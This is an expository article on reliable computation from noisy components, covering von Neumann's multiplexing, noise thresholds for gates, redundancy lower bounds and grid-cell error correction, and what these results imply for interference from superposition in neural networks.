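# Reliable computation from noisy components and what it implies for interpreting neural networks

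## Noise, interference and depth in a neural network

Reliable computation from noisy components is a branch of the theory of computing that studies how a machine can give right answers when its parts introduce errors. It goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on circuits of faulty gates, and it now also applies to artificial neural networks. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, think that large networks represent far more concepts in a layer than the layer can keep separate. Concepts packed this tightly interfere with one another a little at every step. Yet networks with dozens of layers work, so either the interference stays harmless by itself or something in the network removes it.

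### Layers, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most of the theory, that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations, one per neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer's width, or dimension. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

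In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each layer adds its result to what it receives instead of overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. Princeton University's *The Physics of Representations*, a chapter of course notes, compares the stream to a blackboard because layer 10 can read directly what layer 1 wrote. Layer 10 can also read layer 1's errors directly.

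A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues for treating features as directions partly because this is convenient for the network. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. The paper does not settle what counts as a feature, and some concepts in language models seem to need several dimensions, so treating features as directions is a working assumption.

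A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose output layer has to score more than 128,000 possible tokens (words and pieces of words) from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

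The price appears when a later layer wants one feature's value back. It takes a readout, a projection of h onto some direction u, which gives

u·h = xᵢ(u·wᵢ) + the sum of xⱼ(u·wⱼ) over all other features j.

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference. Every other active feature whose direction overlaps with u adds a little to the reading. Sparsity, the condition that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input, keeps the sum of this interference small.

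### How large the interference is

Suppose the directions are random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, its overlap with a second vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/m, and the typical overlap is 1/√m. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03.

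When 20 features are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature should be 0, but it is the sum of 20 overlaps. Each overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Their variances add, so with k active features the reading has variance k/m (the Princeton notes set this as an exercise). Here the standard deviation is √(20/1,000), or about 0.14. If all 20 overlaps were of typical size and had the same sign, the reading would have a magnitude of about 0.63.

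Arranging features more cleverly than at random hardly reduces their average squared overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical result that, for d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs sum to at least d(d − m)/m. Averaged over the d(d − 1) pairs, this bound is almost exactly 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions, and random directions already achieve that. Training can still affect which features overlap, ideally those that seldom occur together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from a structural kind, where related concepts share a subspace because the relation between them matters. The figure of 0.14 is thus a baseline for unrelated features, and the overlaps between real features may be far from it.

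A single layer can tolerate interference of this size. If the reading neuron has a bias of −0.5 and a ReLU, a stray 0.14 becomes zero while a true 1 gets through. Princeton University states that the threshold must lie above the largest interference and below the smallest signal. Here the threshold of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so an absent feature crosses it roughly once in 5,000 readings. With 100,000 stored features, about 20 absent ones would get through on a typical input, as many as are actually active, though most would exceed the threshold by only a few hundredths. In 4,096 dimensions, the same 20 active features produce interference of only 0.07 and such crossings practically vanish, but 200 active features raise the interference to 0.22. The threshold's reliability therefore depends heavily on sparsity. The threshold also doesn't remove interference from the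 readings of features that are present, so a reading of 1.14 instead of 1 comes out as 0.64 instead of 0.5.

The nonlinearity is essential, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. One dimension stores two on-off features, one as +1 and the other as −1, each active independently with probability p. A pair of ReLUs, one for each sign, recovers both features exactly unless both are active at once, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, and both appear absent. At p = 0.05 this decoder accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are.

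### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements. Their network compressed a list of n artificial features into m dimensions, h = Wx, and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training penalised the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. The smallest version had five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

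They also trained a small network to compute the absolute values of more inputs than it had hidden neurons, which it did by sharing neurons between inputs. This was an early case of computation in superposition, where a network computes more features than it has neurons while its inputs and outputs stay in superposition, though in the toy case only part of the process was compressed. These results led to a hypothesis that has shaped the field since, that the networks we observe are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Under this hypothesis, the real network is a compressed, noisy copy of an imagined, much larger network that has a neuron for every feature and no interference.

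According to the 2022 work, it was very unclear what carries over to real networks, and understanding has since improved less than one might expect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, still describe the evidence for superposition in language models as indirect. That evidence is chiefly the success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and its training penalises both error and the use of many directions at once. Many of the learned directions respond to something a person can recognise, and researchers take them as candidate features. That is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score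 close to fully trained ones on several of the standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses those directions.

### What depth adds

The reconstruction model of 2022 compresses the features once and recovers them once, so an error in the output slightly reduces accuracy but has no further effect. In a deep network, the output of one compressed layer is the input of the next, so errors in one layer cause further errors in later layers.

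A crude model shows what is at stake. Let e be the typical error on a readout, let each layer add fresh interference of size s, and let g be the factor by which a layer multiplies the error that reaches it. If old and new errors are unrelated, their squares add:

(new e)² = g²(old e)² + s².

If s = 0.14 and g = 1, so that each layer passes on the error it inherits unchanged, the error after 32 layers is about 0.8, nearly as large as the signal. If g = 2, each layer doubles the inherited error, and the total exceeds the signal by the fourth layer. If g = ½, each layer halves the inherited error, and the total never rises above about 0.16, no matter how many layers follow. The harm from depth therefore depends on whether each layer shrinks or enlarges the error it inherits.

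Errors will probably grow from layer to layer unless something prevents it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found that stacking their one-layer construction could make the error grow exponentially, so they inserted layers to correct it. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, a network that runs many small circuits at once has a similar problem. Without suppression, the error grows at each layer by a factor of about the square root of the ratio between the neurons the circuits would need separately and the neurons the network has. Superposition is useful only when that ratio exceeds 1, and at a ratio of 10 the error roughly triples per layer.

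Signal from the active circuits leaks into circuits that should be idle, whose weights still carry whatever enters them. In the next layer, the idle circuits leak that signal back into the active ones as noise. Because this takes two layers, the largest errors first appear in the second layer. An experiment on a network with one computing layer can therefore succeed without noise reduction, but its success doesn't show what deep networks need.

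### Three things called noise

Interference is in one sense not random, although the arithmetic so far has treated it as if it were. The literature uses "noise" for at least three things.

In the classical theory, noise consists of component faults. A gate gives the wrong output with some probability, or a neuron's output has a random error. For example, in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) let each connection fail with probability p and add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each neuron's output. Faults and errors are drawn afresh each time a component is used.

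Training noise comes from the learning procedure. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and gradient noise arises because each step estimates the best direction in which to change the weights from a small random sample of the data. Both end when training ends, although their effects may remain in the weights.

Interference in a trained network is a fixed function of the weights and the input, so the same input produces the same interference every time, apart from rounding in the hardware. Chance affects the interference earlier, during the training run that determines the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, compares the effective connections between features in two copies of a toy model trained from different random seeds. The connections that served the task were positive in both copies, but those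 due to interference were unrelated from one copy to the other, at least before training had fully converged.

The difference between noise and interference matters because the classical theorems generally assume independent faults. Averaging N neurons with independent noise cuts the error from σ to σ/√N, but running a network N times on the same input and averaging the results does not reduce interference. Extra copies inside the network help only if they lie along different directions, so that each is subject to different interference. Interference can also build up faster than noise across layers. An error of 0.14 that recurs in the same direction at each of 32 layers adds up to 4.5, compared with about 0.8 if the errors were independent.

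Interference also changes the form of the guarantee. With random faults, one can promise that the answer is probably right on every input, whereas with interference the natural promise is that it is right on nearly all inputs, and the exceptions fail every time. An attacker can look for these exceptions by building inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that the attacker can exploit the overlaps between features anew at each layer, so that the errors accumulate. One advantage is that the overlaps are fixed, so training can adjust the weights to counter a particular overlap, whereas a designer cannot know in advance which gate will fail.

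Theorists still often treat interference as random. *Circuits in Superposition 2* models the errors as draws from a normal distribution. It acknowledges that they cannot be fully independent, because the circuits' positions in the network are fixed, but argues that only a tiny part of the error carries over between inputs when few circuits are active. It also suggests adding random noise to a small network's inputs to stand in for interference from earlier layers. Treating interference as random seems reasonable for typical errors on typical inputs, but much less so for the worst inputs.

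### Error correction and fault tolerance

Zlokapa and colleagues also call it vital to distinguish error correction from fault tolerance. In error correction, reliable components repair a damaged signal, as when a reliable computer decodes a message sent over a noisy line. In fault tolerance, every component may err, including those that do the repairing, and the machine as a whole must still compute correctly.

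A trained network doesn't fit neatly into either error correction or fault tolerance. Its arithmetic is reliable, so any repair it performs resembles error correction. But a layer that cleans up features in superposition has to read and write them along overlapping directions, which creates new interference, so it must remove more interference than it adds. Fault-tolerant systems face the same problem, although in a network the interference follows deterministically from the weights and inputs.

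How could a network keep interference from building up over many layers when the repairs also interfere? Do trained networks make such repairs, or do they rely on sparsity and ample width? How could one tell? Language models have activation plateaus, which are regions around a real activation where small changes barely affect later layers. Error correction would produce such plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues consider them only weak evidence for it.

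## Theorems on circuits built from faulty gates

John von Neumann (1952) gave the first proof that a machine can keep errors from accumulating even when its error correction is also faulty. His five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as an essential part of computation rather than an accident. The lectures appeared in print in 1956, and most later theorems on faulty circuits use their model of failure.

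### The model and the decay of a stored bit

Von Neumann's machines consist of "organs", now called gates. A gate takes a few on-off inputs and produces one on-off output. Each time it operates, it gives the opposite of the correct output with probability e, independently of every other gate and of the state of the machine. The rate e is below ½, because a gate that erred more often could be treated as the opposite gate with an error rate below ½. The lectures rely mainly on two kinds of gate. A majority gate has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. A NAND gate has two inputs, and its output is on unless both inputs are on. With suitable conventions, either kind is enough to build any logical function.

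Loss of memory is the simplest example of what such failures cause. Suppose a single gate stores a bit by feeding its output back into its input. If the bit is right with probability r, then after one more cycle it is right with probability (1 − e)r + e(1 − r). Subtracting ½ shows that the distance from ½ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e each cycle. At e = 0.01, a bit that starts out right is still right with probability 0.68 after 50 cycles and 0.51 after 200. Von Neumann stressed that the problem is irrelevance more than falsehood, since the output ends up unrelated to the input. A signal that passes through a long chain of gates degrades in the same way.

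### The majority gate as a restoring step

The remedy is to compute each value several times and vote. Suppose three separate copies of a circuit feed a majority gate, and each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability

M = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The output is wrong if the gate works but most of its inputs are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)M, or if most of its inputs are right but the gate fails, which has probability e(1 − M). Adding the two gives

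new p = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

The vote can reduce errors only if e < 1/6. At p = ½ the formula returns ½ for every e, because inputs without information cannot give an informative output. For the vote to help, an error rate slightly below ½ must move further below it, so the curve of new p against p must have a slope greater than 1 at p = ½. The slope of 3p² − 2p³ is 6p − 6p², which is 3/2 at p = ½, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2e. So (3/2)(1 − 2e) must exceed 1, which gives e < 1/6. If e is 1/6 or more, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every p below ½, because the curve bends upwards there and so lies above its tangent at ½, whose slope is at most 1.

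If each gate fails with probability e = 0.01 and each input is wrong with probability p = 0.1, the first vote lowers the error to about 0.037, the second to 0.014 and the third to 0.011. Once p is small, the chance that two inputs are wrong together is only about 3p², but the last gate still fails once in a hundred uses, even when its inputs are correct. The error therefore settles at about e + 3e², here 0.0103, and can never fall below e. With e = 0.2, the same starting error of 0.1 rises to 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31, and approaches ½.

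The recursion assumes that the three inputs err independently and that they should agree. Gates that compute rather than vote on copies don't meet the second condition, and their output error can be as high as e + 3p. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing gates with votes, and proved that this construction works if e is below 0.0073. More voting at each step would raise this limit, but no arrangement of three-input majority votes works when e is above 1/6.

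The construction also triples the circuit at every step, so a computation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates. Taking a single vote at the end instead would not work, as Shannon (1958) explained in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, because unreliable components would take that vote too. There would have to be votes on the votes, which Shannon likened to the old problem of who watches the watchman.

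### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann's second construction, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of N lines. The bundle means "on" if at least 93% of the lines are on and "off" if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Individual lines still err at least as often as before, but the bit is now encoded in the proportion of active lines, so no single gate can corrupt it.

Each computing step uses N gates in parallel, one for each line. This spreads errors, as von Neumann shows with an example using majority gates and bundles of five lines. Two bundles should be on, but each has one dead line, and the third bundle is correctly off. If the dead lines are in different positions, two of the five output lines are wrongly off, so the share of wrong lines doubles from 20% to 40%. A few such steps would make the message unreadable.

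A restoring organ therefore follows each computing step. In the majority version, it splits each of N lines into three, scrambles the resulting 3N lines and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a proportion a of the incoming lines is wrong, about 3a² − 2a³ of the outgoing lines will be wrong, not counting new gate failures. An error rate of 20% drops to about 10% after one restoring organ and about 3% after a second. The scrambling matters because the three branches of a split line always agree, so a vote among them would correct nothing. The NAND version needs two layers of gates, since each layer inverts the signal.

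Restoration in this sense needs two stable levels. Von Neumann pointed out that a device which pulls every bundle to one level destroys information, because a system with a single stable state cannot store any. The restoring organ pulls each bundle towards the nearer of the two extremes. This also makes large errors permanent, because once more than half the lines of a bundle are wrong, the majority version restores the wrong message.

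Von Neumann calculated how much redundancy is needed when NAND gates fail once in 200 uses. A recalculation from the same formula in the 2010 edition of his lectures gives somewhat higher figures.

| Lines per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation | Recalculated in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

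Each operation takes 3N gates, N to compute and 2N to restore, so the last row requires 60,000 gates in place of one. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, limiting errors to one every eight hours would require 14,000 lines per bundle. Raising that to 17,500 would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann judged the method impractical for the technology of 1952, but not unreasonable for something as finely built as a nervous system. If each gate's probability of failure is above about 0.0107, no bundle size can make this design reliable.

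### How much redundancy is necessary

The table shows reliability improving exponentially with the size of the bundle, which suggests how bundle size should grow with the size of the circuit. If a circuit has G gates and may fail with total probability q, it is enough for each multiplexed gate to fail with probability at most q/G. The bundle then needs a number of lines proportional to log(G/q). Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved in 1977 that every logical function has a reliable noisy circuit larger than its smallest noiseless circuit by a factor proportional to log G, where G is the size of the noiseless circuit. Pippenger showed in 1985 that a constant factor is enough for a broad class of functions.

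Some functions do need the logarithmic factor. The standard example is parity, which is 1 when the number of "on" inputs is odd and 0 otherwise, so changing any one input changes the answer. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991) that a reliable circuit for the parity of n bits needs on the order of n log n gates, while a noiseless one needs only on the order of n. They assume that gates of a few fixed types fail independently with a fixed probability e, and they require the circuit to err with probability at most q < ½ on every input.

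Their argument first moves part of the noise from the gates to the wires. If each gate has at most k inputs, a model in which every wire flips its bit with probability d = e/k, and the gates misbehave a little less to compensate, gives the circuit the same overall behaviour. Suppose an input bit enters the circuit over m wires. With probability dᵐ all of them flip, and nothing further on can recover the bit. Among n bits, about n·dᵐ suffer this fate, and for parity a single one is enough to reverse the answer. So dᵐ must be no larger than about 1/n, and m must grow like log n. In full, the average number of wires per input must be at least

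[ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2q))] / ln(k/e).

For two-input gates with e = 0.01 and q = 0.05, this comes to 1.9 wires per input for a thousand inputs and 3.2 for a million. The theorem establishes the rate of growth, but these figures are far below the thousands of lines in von Neumann's design.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov announced a lower bound of this kind in 1977, but Pippenger and colleagues found that the proof relied on a false lemma. The proof used the probability that exactly one bit is lost, which becomes small again when very many bits are at risk. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, later proved the result in full generality. If a function has sensitivity s, meaning that some input has s bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, then a reliable circuit needs on the order of s log s gates. Even the AND of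 n inputs has sensitivity n, since when all inputs are on, switching any one off changes the output. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* notes that AND and OR therefore also need on the order of n log n noisy gates. These bounds depend on requiring the circuit to be reliable on every input, including the few on which the function is most sensitive.

### How much noise any design can tolerate

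Von Neumann suspected that 1/6 was a limit on computation with three-input gates, not only on majority voting. Hajek and Weller proved this in 1991 for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. When the gates' error rate is below 1/6, there is a fixed error level under ½ such that every logical function has a formula that achieves it. At 1/6 or above, no such level exists, whatever three-input gates the designer chooses.

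Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

e = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / [k·C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the same slope condition as before, applied to a majority vote among k inputs. The impossibility half rests on memory. In a formula with many input variables, some variable must pass through many gates before it reaches the output. If we fix all the other inputs, the formula has to remember that one bit across all those gates. Evans and Schulman showed that at or above the threshold no gate preserves a bit better than a majority vote among independent copies does, and there even the majority vote loses it.

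The best-known result for two-input gates concerns NAND. If a NAND gate fails with probability e and each input is independently on with probability x, the output is on with probability (1 − e) − (1 − 2e)x². Two such layers in a row have two stable levels, one for "on" and one for "off", only if (1 − e)(1 − 2e) exceeds ¾. This gives a threshold of e = (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886. Evans and Pippenger proved that this threshold is exact in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. Their theorem covers formulas made only of NAND gates, whose inputs may be as unreliable as the output. Close to the threshold, the constructions depend on errors cancelling one another, so a gate that fails less often than expected can make the result worse on some inputs.

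The limit for von Neumann's multiplexed design is 0.0107, only about an eighth of this threshold. Tan and Chuang (2023), in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*, calculated that using four layers of NAND gates in the restoring stage, instead of two, raises the limit to about 0.025 when the lines are independent. They report a widely held but unproved conjecture that the limit would approach 0.0886 in circuits too as more layers are added.

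Most real circuits are not formulas, since they use the same intermediate result in several places. For these the known limit comes from information theory. In 1999, Evans and Schulman, in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, found a tight bound on how quickly information about a signal decays as the signal crosses a noisy component. For a gate with failure rate e, at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information survives. At e = 0.1 that is 64%. A gate with k inputs can gather information from k sources, so each layer of gates can at best multiply the total by k(1 − 2e)². If this product is 1 or less, information about the inputs dies out with depth however the designer wires the circuit. Reliable computation therefore requires

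e < ½ − 1/(2√k),

which Yang (2024), in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, describes as the tightest necessary condition known.

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Limit for any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 (NAND gates) | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.276 |
| 9 | 0.297 | 0.333 |

For noise levels between the values in the two columns, these theorems do not establish whether reusing intermediate results lets a circuit tolerate more noise than a formula. The values in both columns rise towards ½ as gates take more inputs, because a vote over more inputs can recover a weaker signal.

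The same reasoning shows that noisy circuits must be deeper. An output that depends on n inputs must receive some information about each of them, so a circuit of depth D needs [k(1 − 2e)²]ᴰ to be at least proportional to n. Without noise, each extra layer of three-input gates can gather information from three times as many inputs. At e = 0.1 the factor is only 1.92, so a large circuit has to be about 1.7 times as deep as one without noise, and at e = 0.2, close to the limit, about 14 times as deep.

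### When redundancy is worth its cost

A designer can also get reliable results by buying better gates. Transistors are so reliable that this is nearly always the right choice for ordinary computers. Tan and Chuang cite an estimate of about ten errors per billion hours for a modern gate, or roughly one error in 3 × 10²⁰ operations at a billion operations per second. They asked when a fault-tolerant design with cheaper gates would achieve the same reliability with fewer resources.

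The overhead of von Neumann's design has three parts. First, the bundles must be wide, with a number of lines proportional to log(1/E), where E is the error rate the designer wants. Second, the restoring layers add depth, and in the NAND version two of every three layers only repair errors. Third, the bundles need extra width because neighbouring gates share some of their inputs, so the lines of a bundle are not independent. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle in the two-layer design works only as well as one with about 47% as many independent lines. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore takes about 1,360 extra lines, compared with 642 if the lines were independent. If bad wiring makes every line in a bundle depend on the same few earlier lines, enlarging the bundle does not reduce the error at all.

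Fault tolerance thus multiplies the resources a circuit needs by a factor that grows like log(1/E). If the resources needed for a single gate with error rate E grow faster than log(1/E), the redundant design needs fewer resources for small enough E. If they grow more slowly, using better gates does. To show how a gate's resource needs might depend on its error rate, Tan and Chuang consider a gate that represents a bit as a signal of strength +R or −R, adds random noise, and errs when the noise pushes the signal past zero. The resources it needs are proportional to R. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the error rate falls like exp(−R²/2σ²), so a modest increase in R achieves what would take a great deal of redundancy. With heavy-tailed noise, where very large disturbances are fairly common, the error rate falls only like a power of R, and redundancy needs fewer resources when the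 target error rate is low enough. An experiment on chips under intense alpha radiation found a relation of this kind. If the noise has an exponential tail, both methods improve at the same rate, and which one needs fewer resources depends on the constants.

By a rough estimate, interference in superposition belongs in this last category. With k active features in m dimensions, the interference on a readout has variance of about k/m, so the chance that it crosses a threshold of ½ falls roughly like exp(−m/8k). To keep that chance down to E, a layer needs a width of about 8k·ln(1/E). If a network could strengthen one feature alone, a stronger signal would work better than redundancy against Gaussian interference. But strengthening all features strengthens their interference equally, so the network has to be wider instead. Since the required width grows like log(1/E), we could not use Tan and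 Chuang's theorem to predict whether a network does better to repair its features or just to be wide.

### From gates to neural networks

One lesson that carries over to neural networks is that restoration has to recur throughout the computation. A final clean-up can't recover a signal that has decayed to chance, and a majority vote that comes too late restores the wrong value. Gács (1986) states that in any unreliable machine, information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

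Restoration also has to be nonlinear. A linear layer that halves the error on a readout also halves the signal. It could remove only the errors if they lay in directions that no feature uses, but features in superposition usually leave no such directions free. The restoring curve 3a² − 2a³ works because it is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle, so it suppresses small deviations while keeping the two messages apart. A ReLU with a negative bias is flat on one side only, so it removes small errors from the readings of absent features but not from those of present ones. A pair of ReLUs can form a step that is flat on both sides.

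The assumption of independent faults does not hold for interference, which is not random. Von Neumann already called independence unrealistic for physical gates, whose failure rates may depend on their inputs and history. The lower bounds do not apply to interference either. Evans and Schulman's limit concerns information that random noise destroys, and a deterministic layer need not destroy any, so a network could in principle undo interference that a noisy circuit could not. Superposition is harder in other ways, because copies of a feature have to share the same m dimensions, while the lines of a bundle are separate wires. If a network stores each feature along r random directions instead of one, r times as many directions are active. Each reading then has interference of variance rk/m, and averaging the r readings only brings it back to k/m, so redundancy inside a layer of fixed width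 gains nothing from averaging alone.

A trained network also has no designer to decide where the restoring layers go. In a doctoral thesis on fault tolerance in unconventional computers, Tan (2024) concludes that the principles are general but that each kind of component needs its own construction. There is some evidence that a designer is not essential. Tan and Chuang cite work in which signs of error correction appeared in noisy logical networks under a process resembling evolution. However, the noise was present during that process, so selection could favor networks that corrected errors.

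Finally, the theorems concern bits. A restoring organ can detect an error because only two levels are permitted, but a feature in a neural network may take any strength, and then a slightly wrong value is indistinguishable from a different correct value. Von Neumann noticed that the proportion of active lines in a large bundle is nearly continuous, and considered computing with it directly, which would carry more information with fewer components. Such a machine would be hard to keep stable, because it would have no fixed levels to return to.

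## Theorems on noisy neurons and continuous signals

Circuits of faulty gates can repair a signal because only two values are valid, whereas a neuron's output may take any value in a range. Protecting continuous values therefore requires either using many more copies or restricting which values are allowed.

### Averaging and rounding

Averaging n copies of a signal divides independent noise by only √n, so reaching a precision of ε takes about (σ/ε)² copies, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one copy. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many copies. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that for bits that flip independently, the number of copies only has to grow like log(1/ε), where ε is now the probability of error, so a tenfold improvement in reliability takes a fixed number of extra copies.

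Averaging is also linear, so it cannot remove an error that looks like a valid signal. A linear map that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must also send 0.14 to 0.14. Rounding to the nearest whole number sends 0.14 to 0 and 0.86 to 1, but it is nonlinear and needs a discrete set of permitted values.

The difference grows with depth. Suppose a value passes through a chain of steps, each adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

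| Steps | Typical error, no correction | Typical error, average of 25 copies | Chance of a wrong value when every step rounds to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00006 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.006 |

Averaging slows the drift by a factor of five but doesn't stop it. Rounding fails only when the noise in a single step exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. But the chain has to round at every step. If it rounds only after 25 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the result is the wrong whole number almost a third of the time.

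A network can combine the two methods by averaging n copies and then rounding to the nearest of a set of values spaced Δ apart. If the noise in each copy has standard deviation σ, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with n, roughly as exp(−nΔ²/(8σ²)). But fitting twice as many values into the same range halves Δ, so the network then needs four times as many copies for the same reliability.

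A restoring step can use a smooth function instead of rounding, but it then tolerates less noise. Zlokapa and colleagues compared two NAND gates for signals of −1 and +1, both with Gaussian noise on their outputs. One gate rounds each input to its sign before computing. The other computes the smooth function (1 − x − y − xy)/2, which is correct for exact inputs. Formulas built from the rounding gate work up to a noise level of about 0.74, while those built from the smooth gate work only up to 0.34. Two layers of the smooth gate can still reduce errors up to a noise level of 0.39, but above 0.34 they don't remove enough error to offset what the circuit adds when it computes between repairs.

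### The grid code

The mammalian brain stores an animal's position, a continuous quantity, in a form that permits much stronger error correction than averaging. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever the animal is at one of the regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal lattice. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings. Along one dimension, the activity of a group with spacing λ gives only a phase, which is the animal's distance past the last lattice point as a fraction of λ. One phase is ambiguous because it recurs every λ, but several phases with different periods together determine the position over a long range.

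A whole-number example illustrates the principle. With periods 3, 4, 5 and 7, each position from 0 to 11 can be stored as its four remainders, so position 8 becomes 2, 0, 3, 1. Because no two periods share a factor, the 420 possible combinations of remainders each correspond to a different position from 0 to 419, and the code uses only 12 of them. If an error changes the remainder for period 5 from 3 to 1, the new combination corresponds to position 176, which is far out of range, so the error is detectable. The error can also be corrected, because position 8 is the only one of the 12 whose remainders differ from the damaged combination in just one place.

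| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 7 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged pattern | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Position 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Position 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Position 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The other nine positions match at most one remainder. The repair works for any single wrong remainder. Two positions that have the same remainders for two periods must differ by a multiple of the product of those periods, which is at least 12, so two different positions in the range share at most one of the four remainders. After one error, the correct position still has three matches and every other position has at most two. If the code used all 420 positions, it could store 35 times as many values but could not detect or repair any errors.

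Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011), in the *Supporting Information* to their *Nature Neuroscience* article, illustrated what this means for repeated computation. They treated each pixel of an image as a position between 0 and 255 and put it through 20 rounds of noise and decoding. The grid code had 18 periods, from 10 to 78 units, with 50 neurons for each. They compared it with an ordinary population code, also of 900 neurons, in which each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value. The noise in the ordinary code was about 6 units per round, which adds up to about 27 over 20 rounds if nothing removes it. The images stored in the ordinary code were badly degraded, while those in the grid code stayed close to the originals.

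Their calculations explain the gap. Adding neurons to an ordinary code only averages the noise, whereas adding periods to a grid code multiplies the number of distinguishable combinations. For a fixed range of positions, the grid code's error relative to the ordinary code's therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of periods. The responses must be periodic, because neurons with single peaks of many different widths do no better than the ordinary code. However, if noise shifts all the phases consistently, the result is the codeword of a neighbouring position, and no decoder can recognise it as an error. A grid code for a continuous position therefore prevents large errors but not small ones. The small ones can be removed only if the position comes from a discrete list.

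### Building a reliable neuron from noisy ones

Zlokapa and colleagues turned this code into a way of computing. Their theorem, in a 2024 revision titled *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, covers both faults in their noise model at once: connections fail with probability p, and neurons' outputs have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If p and σ are each below a positive threshold, a network of these noisy neurons, each with a limited number of connections, can evaluate any logical formula of N gates with a total error of at most ε. The number of neurons grows like N times a power of log(N/ε).

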